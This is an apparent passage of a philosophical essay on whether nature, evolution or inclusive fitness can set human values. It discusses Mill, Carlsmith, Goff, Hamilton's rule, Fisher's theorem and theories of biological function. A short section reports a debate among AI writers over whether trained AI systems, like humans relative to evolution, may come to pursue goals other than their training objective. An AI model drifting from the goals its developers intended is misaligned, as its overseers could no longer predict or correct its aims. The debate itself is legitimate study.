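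*On green*, a more recent essay by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, makes Mill's point with a redwood tree. Suppose you respect an ancient redwood because it has survived so long, and you take its survival as a mark of nature's approval. Carlsmith observes that if you cut the tree down, then by the same reasoning nature apparently approves of the lumber instead. He concludes that nature in the widest sense can't guide a choice, because every option becomes part of nature once somebody takes it. A defender could pick a narrower standard, such as the tendency of entropy to increase, but would then have to explain why that tendency deserves to be followed.

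If nature is what happens without human action, Mill thinks that following it would be irrational, because nearly all action is meant to change the spontaneous course of things. Digging, ploughing and wearing clothes all interfere with it. He also thinks that following nature would be immoral, because disease, storms and hunger kill people slowly and painfully, whether or not they deserve it, and a person who deliberately did the same would be a monster. In 1893, T. H. Huxley reached a similar verdict on the struggle for existence.

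People who appeal to nature usually have only some part of it in mind, so a defender will say that Mill attacks a position almost nobody holds. Mill anticipated this objection. If something's happening in nature were a sufficient reason to do it, people would have a reason to act as destructively as a hurricane. If only some parts of nature are fit to follow, people need a standard to choose among them, and they are then relying on that standard, rather than on nature, to decide how to act.

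Mill argues against taking human instinct, the most tempting part of nature to choose, as a standard. He says almost every virtue is a victory over instinct, as courage is over fear. His evidence is poor. Much of it is contemptuous generalisation about "savages" and foreigners, and he gives too little weight to the sympathy and guilt that many psychologists now think people are born disposed to feel. But he doesn't need such a sweeping claim. He mentions people who take pleasure in cruelty or in dominating others, and if even a few natural impulses are as bad as these, being natural doesn't make an impulse good. Appealing to human nature after a good upbringing doesn't help either, because, as Mill points out, whoever chose the upbringing must already have had a standard.

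Mill's dilemma covers only two meanings of "nature", and he admits that the word has many more. When Aquinas says that sight is natural to human beings, he means that it belongs to a healthy member of the kind. He would call blindness contrary to the nature of the eye even in someone born blind without any human action, so he doesn't mean merely that people see, or that they see when nobody interferes. On this third meaning, people can fail to live according to nature, which avoids Mill's first objection, and living according to nature doesn't include having cholera, which avoids his second. Philippa Foot's account of natural goodness uses a similar idea. Whether the idea works depends on whether living things really have natures that determine what counts as a defect in them, a question Mill doesn't settle in his essay.

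### A good creator and the Euthyphro question

Religious belief can give people a reason to trust the natural order that the facts alone do not. If a perfectly good, all-powerful, all-knowing being created the world, then everything in it exists because that being had a good reason to create or allow it. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, says that in such a world an "ought" lies somewhere underneath every "is", and that a believer can trust this even when she can't see how. If the creator used evolution to give people their values, then evolution had a good purpose, and the direction claim and the authority claim would both look much stronger.

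However, the creator may only *allow* some things. If God permits famine so that people will learn to help one another, the right response to a famine is to end it. A believer can be sure that everything fits into a good plan without knowing which parts of the world people are meant to preserve and which they are meant to fix.

Mill added a second dilemma. If God is all-powerful, God intended whatever happens, including people's use of umbrellas and cures for toothache, so no human action could go against the plan. If God is good but limited, some human inclinations may come from obstacles that God couldn't overcome, so people can find out what God intends only by working out what is good. Mill preferred the second view, and thought it meant that people should help God by improving nature.

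In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Mulgan, in *The ethics of ET*, draws a similar distinction for a creator, who might create moral facts along with everything else or create the universe in response to moral facts that already hold.

If the creator's will makes things good, then whatever the creator wants from human beings is good, and a fact about the creator's will settles a question of value. But if the creator had wanted parents to neglect their children, neglect would have been good. It also becomes hard to see what believers are praising when they call the creator good, since any creator who approved of its own will would count as good.

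Suppose instead that the creator wants parents to love their children because such love is good. The creator's purposes are then excellent evidence of what is good, since the creator doesn't make mistakes, but they don't make it good. A person who could see for herself that this love is good would have the same reason to love her children, no matter what had produced her or for what purpose.

Some theists reject both options. Robert Adams, in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), holds that God's own nature is the standard of goodness, and that other things are good by resembling it. On this view, God couldn't have made cruelty good, because a loving God would need a different nature to favour it. This is probably the best reply available, but it places the standard in God's character, so a fact about the natural world would carry authority only so far as it reflected that character. Natural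 selection could reflect it only if a good being were using the process.

### Cosmic purpose without a caring God

Several philosophers who reject the traditional God still think that the universe has a direction. Thomas Nagel, an atheist, argues in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that physics and natural selection can't fully explain consciousness, reason or the knowledge of value. He suggests that there may be teleological laws, which favour some outcomes because of where they lead, without anyone having to intend the result. Ordinary physical laws relate a system's next state to its present one. Where they allow several next states, a teleological law would make those on the way to life and mind more likely than they would be by chance alone.

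Elliott Sober objected in a review that something can be remarkable without having been likely. A lottery winner may be astonished by her luck, but her win doesn't suggest that the draw favoured her. Nagel would reply that minds capable of understanding the universe are not like one winning ticket among millions. But he hasn't proposed a law precise enough to test.

Philip Goff, in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), relies on evidence from physics that several constants seem to lie in the narrow ranges that permit life. Had the constant that drives the accelerating expansion of the universe been much larger, for instance, matter would have spread out too quickly to form stars. Goff compares two hypotheses. On one, the constants have their values by chance. On the other, they have those values because these allow things of great value to exist. By Bayes's theorem,

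odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if there is a purpose ÷ probability of the evidence if it was chance).

If constants that permit life are vastly more probable given a purpose, then observing such constants can make even an initially unlikely purpose credible. The usual rival explanation is that there are many universes with different constants, and observers can find themselves only in one that permits life. Goff thinks this reasoning is a gambler's fallacy. Someone who walks into a casino and sees a double six should not infer that people have been rolling dice there all night. Defenders of the multiverse answer that the comparison leaves out the selection effect, since the visitor could have seen a different roll, but no one could observe a universe without observers. The dispute is unresolved, and it is unclear how to assign probabilities to constants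 of nature at all.

Even if Goff is right, his hypothesis would be an odd source of moral guidance. It says that the universe has certain features *because* they lead to valuable things, so people can't tell what it predicts unless they already have some idea of what is valuable. Learning that the constants favour conscious life would show them that the universe promotes something they already had reason to care about.

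Tim Mulgan describes a less comforting purpose. He considers what would follow if we discovered life that arose independently of life on Earth. Humans have searched only a tiny part of the galaxy, so finding a second case nearby would suggest that life is common everywhere. It would then be puzzling that we see no long-lasting civilisations. Perhaps every species able to build one discovers objective values that lead it to do something else. Mulgan thinks such values would fit well with a God.

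The same discovery would weaken an argument that God cares about human beings. Theists have said that the universe follows intelligible laws so that its inhabitants can understand it, and humans are the only known inhabitants who can. If there are many others, humans may not matter to that purpose. Mulgan calls the resulting view, that the universe has a purpose to which human beings are irrelevant, ananthropocentric purposivism. He says that his conclusions are very speculative, and there are alternatives to each step of his argument. For example, a universal technical obstacle would explain the silence without any objective values.

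The view is useful even to someone who doubts it, because it separates the question of whether the universe has a purpose from the question of whether that purpose can guide human choices. People tend to confuse the two. Suppose the purpose of the universe is that some vastly more intelligent species should contemplate mathematics near a black hole. That purpose might be a good one, but knowing it would not help a parent decide whether to stay at home with a sick child.

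### Wasps, cod and the evidence against a benign order

In 1860 Charles Darwin wrote to the botanist Asa Gray that he could not persuade himself that a beneficent and omnipotent God would have deliberately created the Ichneumonidae, wasps whose larvae grow on or inside other insects. In many species the female lays her eggs in a living caterpillar, and the larvae eat it from within, often leaving the vital organs until last, which keeps the food fresh.

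Mill had argued more generally that if anything in nature looks designed, it is the equipment with which animals hunt and devour one another, and that many of these animals can't live on any other food. On this view, writers who looked for God's purposes in the anatomy of the eye should have looked for them in claws as well.

In a stable population, the proportion of offspring that die before breeding depends on how many eggs each female lays. A large female cod can release several million eggs in a season. Suppose that a female lays five million in her lifetime. On average, two of her offspring live to breed, replacing her and a mate, and the other 4,999,998 die first. In general, if each female lays *N* eggs in her lifetime, the proportion that die before breeding is 1 − 2/*N*. For a songbird that lays twenty eggs in her life, it is 90 per cent.

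The arithmetic is a count of deaths, not of suffering. Most of the cod die as eggs, which almost certainly feel nothing, or as larvae a few millimetres long, and nobody knows whether the larvae feel anything. Nor is it certain that caterpillars feel pain. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a model of how evolution would shape pleasure and pain to argue that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 he and Zach Groff reported an error in the model and found that the corrected version does not settle which is greater. Individual stories need checking too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, has described an experiment in which a biologist selected beetles for low population and the beetles took to eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith looked up the paper and found less cannibalism in those beetles than in the controls.

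Nobody seriously doubts that many wild animals have suffered, including mammals that burned in forest fires millions of years before the first human. Their suffering is a hard case for theists, who often explain evil as a consequence of human freedom, because that explanation can't account for suffering before humans existed. Carlsmith reports that C. S. Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart extend the explanation to fallen angels, whose free choices damaged the natural world. On this view, nature as people find it is partly the work of demons, which gives believers a reason not to take nature as a guide.

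### Deep atheism

None of this evidence suggests that nature is malicious. Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence as such, a stance he finds above all in Yudkowsky. Besides not believing in God, a deep atheist doesn't expect other large and powerful things to turn out well on their own.

One of Carlsmith's arguments for this stance concerns what to expect before looking at the evidence. If a murder has a million possible suspects, a detective needs a lot of evidence to single out one of them, because any particular suspect is probably innocent. Similarly, being good is a particular way for things to be, so we shouldn't expect it by default, just as we don't expect to find a sandcastle after shaking a box of sand. A good creator would be a reason to expect goodness anyway. Without one, an arbitrary fact is most likely neutral, since being bad is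 also a particular way to be.

Carlsmith admits that the argument is far from rigorous and that it depends on one's ethics. If what matters is the absence of suffering, an arbitrary arrangement of sand or anything else is probably fine, because most arrangements contain no suffering. A view focused on suffering is therefore surprisingly optimistic until one considers the suffering that actually exists. Carlsmith also stresses that evidence can quickly outweigh any such starting point, just as seeing cars in the street shows that they exist even though most arrangements of atoms are not cars.

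The argument is also limited because human likes and dislikes developed in response to people's surroundings, so the facts people encounter are not a random sample with respect to what they care about. Warmth, food and company, for example, are common where humans live, and humans like them. The assumption that a fact is probably neutral is therefore a poor guide to everyday life. It is a better guide to the target of evolution, which has operated for billions of years, mostly on bacteria. Anyone who says this target is worth adopting needs evidence that it is good. The argument doesn't rule out finding such evidence, and it applies even if ethical naturalism is true, since most natural properties are not goodness.

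The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen accepts part of this picture. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) writes that the laws of physics don't obviously suggest a friendly universe, yet people live in a fairly friendly corner of it and have made it friendlier. That depends on facts that could easily have been otherwise. Small physical systems like human beings can discover simple theories that work and use them to change their surroundings. Stable systems that copy and repair themselves can arise and evolve. Nielsen calls his position "optimistic cosmism", the view that the universe doesn't care about us but that we can still build immune systems, courts and cities in which many people live long lives.

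Nielsen raises two difficulties for optimistic cosmism. First, creatures who can wonder about the universe must live in one that permits them to exist, so they should not be too surprised that theirs does. Second, the universe may also permit technologies that destroy every civilisation that discovers them, a possibility Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen says the prospect of superintelligent machines is testing his optimism. Physics allows both hospitals and hydrogen bombs, so the fact that it allows something is not a reason to build it. Optimistic cosmism gives people grounds for hope, and perhaps for gratitude, but they still have to decide for themselves what to build.

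Nielsen also wonders whether friendliness is a parochial idea, since sharks and amoebas have little or none of it, and whether the caterpillar's fate is terrible only from a mammal's point of view. Only some animals can be appalled by the wasp, but if the caterpillar is in pain, that pain is bad for the caterpillar, even though it isn't a mammal and has no concept of friendliness.

### Valuing nature without obeying it

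Many people who agree with all of this still love forests and would be horrified to see a species die out. Aldo Leopold, an American forester, offered a theory to support such feelings in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). He thought that people should see themselves as members of a community that includes soils, waters, plants and animals, and that an action is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of that community. This is a demanding bridge premise. The philosopher Tom Regan objected that it would allow people to sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole, and called it environmental fascism. Leopold's defenders reply that he meant to add to the duties people already have towards each other. On either reading, he tells people to protect the community because it is valuable, not to behave as its other members do.

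Holmes Rolston distinguished different senses of following nature in a 1979 paper, *Can and Ought We to Follow Nature?* He agrees with Mill that people can't help following the laws of nature, and that nature is no model for how they should treat one another. But he thinks they can follow nature in the sense of finding value in it and letting that value guide their interest. He also thinks they can learn from nature their place in it and how to live well there.

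Valuing nature is not always easy to distinguish from obeying it, as two cases Rolston discusses from Yellowstone National Park show. In 1983 a bison fell through river ice. Some visitors tried unsuccessfully to pull it out with a rope, and the park authorities, whose policy was to let nature take its course, would not let anyone kill it to end its suffering. Rolston defended them. This looks very much like obeying nature, and Mill would have asked why a rule against interfering should count for more than the bison's pain. But the following year, when melting ice stranded a grizzly bear and her cubs on an island, the park rescued them. Grizzlies, unlike bison, were a threatened species there. If the authorities had simply been obeying nature, they would have left the bears there. They cared more about wild populations and species than about individual animals, which is a value judgment that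 people can challenge on its merits.

In another essay, *Loving a world you don't trust*, Carlsmith separates valuing something from trusting it, by which he means counting on it to turn out well. You might love your five-year-old son without letting him manage your money, or admire a bear while keeping bear spray to hand. In the same way, Carlsmith thinks, a person can feel love, reverence and even something like forgiveness for the world without expecting it to be good or pretending that cancer isn't bad. He compares this to G. K. Chesterton's loyalty to the universe, which Chesterton likened to patriotism. For Chesterton, the sadness of a thing you love is a reason to love it more, and someone loyal to a country in this way will often want to change it.

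Loving what exists can also give people reasons they would overlook if they only compared possible worlds. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought there was some reason to keep his Oxford college even if one could replace it with a better one, because it was valuable and already there. Carlsmith feels something similar about redwoods and about the northern white rhinoceros, whose last male died in 2018. People wept for it, though they don't weep for species that never evolved. This attachment gives some weight to what nature happens to have produced, so it goes further than the evidence reading. But it applies only to things that are valuable, so it gives no one a reason to preserve smallpox.

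Carlsmith points out that deep atheists who consult their own hearts also take guidance from something nature made, so they face the is-ought gap too. But a person who steps between a chainsaw and a redwood usually starts from the thought that the tree is worth protecting, just as people start from the thought that kindness is good. A critic can directly dispute whether the tree is worth protecting.

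## Whether natural selection has a target

Someone can doubt that the natural order is good and still think that natural selection has a target. The direction claim is only that a target exists, and any reason for people to share it has to come from the authority claim. The usual candidate is inclusive fitness, because biologists have explained much animal behaviour by asking how it helps copies of an animal's genes, including those in its relatives.

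### Hamilton's rule

Their best-known success concerns altruism, which in biology means behaviour that lowers the actor's own reproduction and raises someone else's. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours it:

*rb > c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the altruist gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own to help another bird raise three more. If the other bird is her full sister, *rb* is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for helping in this way will spread. If the other bird is a first cousin, *rb* is 3 × 1/8 = 0.375, and the gene will become rarer.

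The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have said that he would give up his life for two siblings or eight first cousins. *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo 1997) works out the sibling case. Haldane's death counts as −1, and saving two siblings who would otherwise have died counts as 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the net effect is zero. If he also saves a cousin, there is a net gain of 0.125.

Animals can follow the rule without doing arithmetic. Sinervo describes an experiment in which David Pfennig reared tiger salamander larvae, which sometimes eat one another, in tubs with full siblings, half-siblings or unrelated larvae. Cannibalism was most common among unrelated larvae and least common among full siblings. Pfennig suggested that larvae that hatch and feed together pick up the same smell from their food. A larva that spares whatever smells familiar will usually spare its relatives, even without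 a concept of kinship.

### Organisms as if they had a goal

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to show that organisms maximise their inclusive fitness in more than a loosely figurative sense. He connects the equations for changes in gene frequency with the mathematics of optimisation, which describes an agent choosing the best available option by some measure. In a 2006 paper he proved, under stated assumptions, that if every organism in a population maximises its inclusive fitness, selection is not changing any gene frequencies and no available variant would spread. If some organisms do better than others by that measure, selection changes gene frequencies accordingly. A biologist can therefore treat an organism *as if* it were choosing the option that maximises its inclusive fitness.

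Grafen's result does not show that selection will bring a population to this state. The proof also assumes that the effects of different helpers add together. If two birds can drive off a hawk together but neither can do it alone, neither bird's help has a fixed benefit *b*, and the proof does not apply.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one, as people do when they talk about what Mother Nature wants. He thinks it can be reasonable to treat an organism as an agent if its traits work together towards a single overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. Conflict between genes in the same body undermines that unity. He is more doubtful about treating selection as an agent, partly because it doesn't reliably produce the fittest population available.

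Grafen's result cannot by itself establish the direction claim, because that claim is about the process. A river sorts pebbles by size along its bed without aiming to. A defender of the direction claim can fairly reply that a river reliably carries pebbles downstream, and that a reliable tendency is enough to count as a target. But this requires selection to tend towards one thing, which it does not do in several well-studied cases.

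### Sons and daughters

Many animals produce roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters, even where a few males could fertilise all the females. R. A. Fisher gave the standard explanation in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). In a population of 20 males and 80 females, where each female raises ten young and the males contribute only sperm, the 800 young have 20 fathers. The average male therefore has 40 offspring while the average female has ten, so a parent gets four times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. A heritable tendency to have sons will spread, which makes males more common and reduces their advantage. The advantage disappears when the sexes are equally common, provided that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

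The population would grow faster with more females. A hundred animals produce 800 young if 80 of them are female, but only 500 if 50 are. Selection has therefore slowed the population's growth by evening out the sex ratio. A farmer who wants more cattle does the opposite and keeps a few bulls with many cows.

Once the sex ratio is equal, no parent can get more grandchildren by having more of one sex, so each does as well as it can in Grafen's sense. The population could still grow faster if more of its members were female. A couple who wanted to adopt selection's target would need to know whether to care about their own number of grandchildren or the growth of the population, because only the second would give them a reason to hope for daughters.

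Some species do produce far more daughters than sons, including wasps in which brothers compete for the same few mates. In *Multilevel selection*, Goodnight (2005) counts explaining these unequal sex ratios among the great successes of thinking about selection above the level of the individual.

### A gene that harms its carriers

An animal usually has two copies of each gene, and each copy normally has an even chance of getting into a given sperm or egg. Some house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t-haplotype that breaks this rule. According to Sinervo, a male with one copy passes it to 85 to 95 per cent of his sperm. A male with two copies is sterile.

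A short calculation shows how far this can go. Take a large population in which mice mate at random, females pass on the t-haplotype normally, and it has no other effects. Let *k* be its share of a one-copy male's sperm. Once it has stopped spreading, it makes up the same share, *q*, of the eggs and the sperm that form each generation. Then 2*q*(1 − *q*) of the males have one copy, and *q*² of them have two copies and are sterile. The remaining 1 − *q*² supply all the sperm, so the share of sperm that carry the t-haplotype is

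2*kq*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*²) = 2*kq* / (1 + *q*)

This must equal *q*, so *q* = 2*k* − 1. If *k* is 0.9, the t-haplotype reaches a share of 0.8, and 64 per cent of males are sterile.

In the wild the t-haplotype is much less common than such calculations predict. The geneticist Richard Lewontin suggested in 1962 that this is because mice live in small groups, and a group in which every male is sterile dies out, along with its copies of the t-haplotype. Genes elsewhere in the mouse's DNA would also spread faster if they suppressed the t-haplotype, since sterile males don't pass them on and they don't benefit from the t-haplotype's advantage in sperm.

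In mice, selection among the sperm of a single male favours the t-haplotype, while selection among males and among groups works against it. A biologist can add these effects together to predict how common the t-haplotype will be, but the sum is not a goal that any mouse could have. Anyone who claimed that a mouse should follow selection would have to specify which of its genes it should favour.

### Wade's beetles

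In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding so that their group does not run out of food. George Williams and other biologists replied that an animal that bred freely would leave more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so its descendants would take over the group. Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes a simulation that illustrates how demanding the conditions for group selection are. In the simulation, altruism reduces an individual's fitness by 3 per cent, and groups made up entirely of altruists do twice as well as selfish ones. Altruists survive alongside selfish individuals in groups of 25 but disappear in groups of 50.

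Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, created laboratory conditions that are rare in nature. He kept flour beetles in separate populations. Every 37 days, he founded the next set from the populations with the most adults in one treatment and from those with the fewest in another. In the control populations, selection could act only among individuals within each population.

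The groups responded within three or four generations. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds populations in the large-group treatment averaged 178 beetles, and those in the small-group treatment averaged 20. The control populations fell from over 200 adults to about 50, which Wade attributed to selection among individuals. So in the large-group treatment, selection within populations pushed numbers down while selection among populations pushed them up.

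Goodnight lists a dozen laboratory experiments like this, on organisms including hens and cress plants, all of which found a significant response. One likely reason is that Wade kept the members of each successful group together when he founded new groups, so differences between groups could build up. Many earlier models assumed that members of different groups would mix. These experiments show that group selection can be powerful, but not that it often is in the wild, where nobody sorts organisms into groups and chooses which groups reproduce.

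Goodnight also reinterprets the *r* in Hamilton's rule as the share of a trait's variation that lies between groups rather than within them. He treats kinship as only one of the things that can make groups differ. On this reading, biologists can often describe the same change either as selection for helping relatives or as selection for successful groups. Whether the target was the good of the family or the good of the group may then depend on which description they choose.

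Yudkowsky's story of cannibal beetles is about this experiment. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* he cites Wade's 1976 paper and says the beetles ate "especially female larvae". Wade writes in the abstract that cannibalism rates changed, but not in which direction. Carlsmith based his contrary finding on a chart in the paper. He also reads the chart as showing about the same rates of cannibalism in the small-group and large-group treatments. He found nothing about female larvae in particular. If he has read the chart correctly, the paper does not support Yudkowsky's story. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may have meant another paper, and Goodnight lists an experiment on population size and cannibalism that Wade published in 1980.

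Yudkowsky's general argument does not depend on the beetle story. Selecting small groups favours anything that makes a group small, whether its members lay fewer eggs, develop more slowly or eat each other's young. People who find restraint attractive tend to think of it first, but that doesn't make it more likely to evolve. If the beetles selected for small groups ate fewer young than the controls, though, something else kept their numbers down. It may have been low fertility, which would be closer to what Wynne-Edwards had in mind.

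Wade set the only targets in the experiment. He selected for large populations in one set of tubes and small populations in another, and the beetles evolved in opposite directions.

### What Fisher's theorem says

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection seems to support the direction claim better. According to the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly how much organisms differ in fitness because of their genes. Variance cannot be negative, so for decades many biologists took the theorem to mean that selection never lowers a population's average fitness.

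Suppose half the moths in a population leave three surviving offspring each and the other half leave four, and every moth breeds true. Average fitness is 3.5, and the variance is 0.25. In the next generation the two types make up 3/7 and 4/7 of the population, so the average rises to 25/7, or about 3.57. The increase, about 0.07, is the variance divided by the old average, which is the form the theorem takes when generations don't overlap.

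This calculation assumes that the two types go on leaving three and four offspring. In 1972 George Price showed that Fisher had never claimed that they would. Price divided the change in average fitness into two parts:

total change = change due directly to selection + change due to everything else

The theorem is about the part due directly to selection, which is the change that the new gene frequencies would cause if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same. "Everything else" includes worse weather, new diseases, crowding and the effects of genes in new combinations, all of which Fisher counted as changes in the environment. If the moths become so numerous that food runs short and both types leave half as many offspring, average fitness falls to about 1.8, but the theorem is still true. Price concluded that the theorem was correct but less important than Fisher had thought.

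Selection can even lower average fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala takes an example from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick. Some bushes in a population evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. The plants with trunks spread until every plant has one. By then they are shading one another and using resources for wood that they once used for fruit, so each leaves fewer offspring than the original bushes did, even though selection favoured the taller plant at every step.

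Another of the textbook's examples has no end point. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill their competitors and take over. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that make only the antidote spread. Once no bacteria make the toxin, the antidote is a waste too, and bacteria that make neither spread. These have no protection, so making the toxin is an advantage again. The fitter type wins each round, but the cycle doesn't progress towards a target.

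### Sugar and contraception

Even where selection has steadily favoured traits that raise fitness, it need not have produced creatures that want fitness. Our ancestors got most of their sugar from fruit and honey, which also supplied energy they needed. Those who liked the taste ate more of these foods and left more descendants, who still like it now that sugary food is easy to get. Someone who eats a third doughnut wants the doughnut and isn't misjudging how to have more children. Diet drinks are a clearer example, because people buy them for the sweet taste even though the sweetener has no calories.

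The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. Before sweet food was plentiful, sweetness, energy and surviving children tended to go together, so the history of selection does not identify any one of them as what people should now pursue. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory of biological function can identify one.

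Contraception is the standard example of how people can satisfy a drive without producing its old effect. The desire for sex spread because it led to children, and couples who use contraception satisfy that desire while preventing pregnancy. If men were trying to maximise their fitness, they would pay sperm banks to take their donations, but in many countries sperm banks pay the donors.

Sotala thinks this example misdescribes human history. Contraception may be fairly new, but people have always been able to limit their families by infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful. He infers that evolution gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that modern couples still use it in new circumstances. They want sex for its own sake, and many also want to have or look after children,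 but none of these is a desire for fitness. The pattern of family sizes fits Sotala's account, but it would also appear if people learned from their neighbours how many children they could manage. The recent fall in birth rates is also partly due to cultural evolution.

### Whether humans have departed from the target

Sotala was contributing to a dispute among people who write about AI. Engineers train an AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure. Some writers look to human evolution for clues about whether the trained system will pursue the measure itself. Nate Soares argues that evolution is a warning that it may not. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When humans became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not make it their reason for eating and having sex, and they invented condoms.

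Jacob Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the results matter more than the motives. Taking an ordinary great ape species as a mild success, he estimates that humans have done more than ten thousand times better, measured by something like the number of copies of their genes. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find signs of it, such as clever dinosaurs that suddenly died out or ruined cities built by early pachyderms.

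The comments on Cannell's essay focus on how to measure success in evolution. One critic says that selection promotes genes that increase their *share* of the gene pool, whatever happens to the pool's total size. The critic imagines a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, while each copy slightly reduces reproduction across the whole species.

Suppose a non-carrier of a gene leaves 1 − 0.5*p* offspring, where *p* is the proportion of the population that carries the gene, and a carrier always leaves 10 per cent more. Carriers do better in every generation, so the gene spreads to the whole population. By then *p* is 1 and each individual leaves 0.55 offspring, so the species declines towards extinction. A gene with the opposite effects would have saved the species, but selection within the species would have removed it.

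By this measure, people who choose to have two children when they could have raised six fall well short, however many humans there are. Cannell objects that the measure would give a perfect score to a gene that took over a species while cutting its numbers from a million to ten. He also points out that species and groups replicate too, and that selection among them works against such genes. His critic accepts this but thinks selection within species is far more powerful. The critic also complains that if you pick out the most striking result of a search and call it the target, you can never find that a search has missed.

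Both sides assume that evolution was selecting for fitness in some form. Sotala denies this, using the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which the gene variant for pale wings makes up 60 per cent of the copies. He lets all the pale moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and the variant rises to 67.5 per cent. Fitness here is the number of copies that each existing copy passes on, which is 45 for the pale variant and 32.5 for the dark one. But the breeder was selecting for pale wings, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly he favoured them. In the wild, selection by birds favoured pale peppered moths in England until soot blackened the cities, then dark ones, then pale ones again when the air became cleaner.

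The comparison with a breeder is imperfect, because a breeder has a preference that explains which moths he picks, whereas a hungry bird just eats the moths it can see. Saying that selection in the wild was "for" pale wings is therefore also shorthand. A defender of fitness as the target can correctly add that pale moths, dark moths and tall plants have fitness in common, but this is only because biologists apply the word to whatever tends to leave more offspring in the circumstances. Knowing that they share it doesn't help us predict which traits will be favored next.

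The parties to this dispute largely agree about the facts: people use contraception, there are more than eight billion of them, and few think about their genes when deciding whether to have a child. They disagree about which measure to apply, and biologists use all of them. The adoptive couple do badly by inclusive fitness but make almost no difference to the size of the human population. They are also acting on a trait that selection favoured, since Sotala's list of evolved desires includes wanting to protect children who are not one's own. Saying that the couple have gone against evolution assumes one of these measures, and there is no biological reason to choose it over the others.

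## Biological function and the good of a living thing

A heart that does not pump is defective, and a cardiologist can establish this without asking what anybody values. If parental love also has a function, perhaps a person's values can be healthy or defective in the same way. A theory of function might then identify one thing that human dispositions are for, which the various measures of fitness could not do.

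### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The noise helps doctors, but only pumping is the heart's function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference by proposing that a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. Only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

Christopher Boorse replied with a story about a laboratory hose that springs a leak. The escaping gas knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak persists because it knocks him out, but knocking him out is not its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this problem by bringing in natural selection. On their selected effects account, a trait's function is whatever it did in ancestors that caused selection to favour it. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well lived to breed, so pumping is the function of every heart today, even one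 that has stopped. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes a prominent rival, the causal role account, on which a function is any causal role that a trait plays in a complex system. That account has more trouble with defects, because a heart that has stopped no longer plays the role.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, explain a trait's function by what the trait does now. On their account, a trait has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation of a system that in turn maintains the trait. A heart, for example, circulates blood, which carries oxygen to the body's tissues, including the heart itself. The system must also have different parts that do different jobs. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it has no such parts and so no functions.

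Semen is an awkward case for the organisational account of function, because a man can live without producing any. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, extend the account to cover it by treating parents and offspring as stages of one organisation that continues through reproduction. Semen helps to maintain that organisation, even though it doesn't keep the man alive.

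Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact copy of a living man. The copy has no ancestors, so his heart has no function on the selected effects account. On the organisational account, his heart has a function as soon as it starts helping to keep him alive. If he had a heart attack, he would have as much reason to call an ambulance as anyone else. A person's reason to look after his heart therefore can't depend on its evolutionary history.

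A part's present contribution to a self-maintaining system doesn't supply the reason either. Secret police help to maintain the dictatorship that pays and arms them, but it doesn't follow that the dictatorship ought to continue. A man who wants no more children isn't making a mistake by having a vasectomy, even though it stops two ducts from doing what both accounts count as their function. Doctors treat most malfunctions because they cause pain, disability or death, which people have reason to avoid.

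It isn't clear that a couple's love for an unrelated adopted child is a malfunction. Parental love presumably spread because it made people look after the infants in their care, who were usually their own. The couple's love has the same effect, but without a later result, the survival of their genes. Millikan points out that most sperm never fertilise an egg, although that is their function. A heart that pumps normally in someone who is bleeding to death is not defective either. A critic of the couple could say instead that the function of parental love is to care for genetic offspring. Both descriptions fit the history, since for most of our ancestors the infants in their care were their genetic offspring.

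### Self-maintenance and the origin of value

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces the difference between good and bad to the way living things maintain themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A living thing must constantly rebuild itself from resources it takes in, and it dies if the process stops. Biologists call this process autopoiesis, or self-production.
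2. Some conditions therefore help a living thing to continue, and others threaten it.
3. Natural selection has given organisms mechanisms for seeking helpful conditions and avoiding threatening ones.
4. This distinction between what helps and what threatens is the origin of value.

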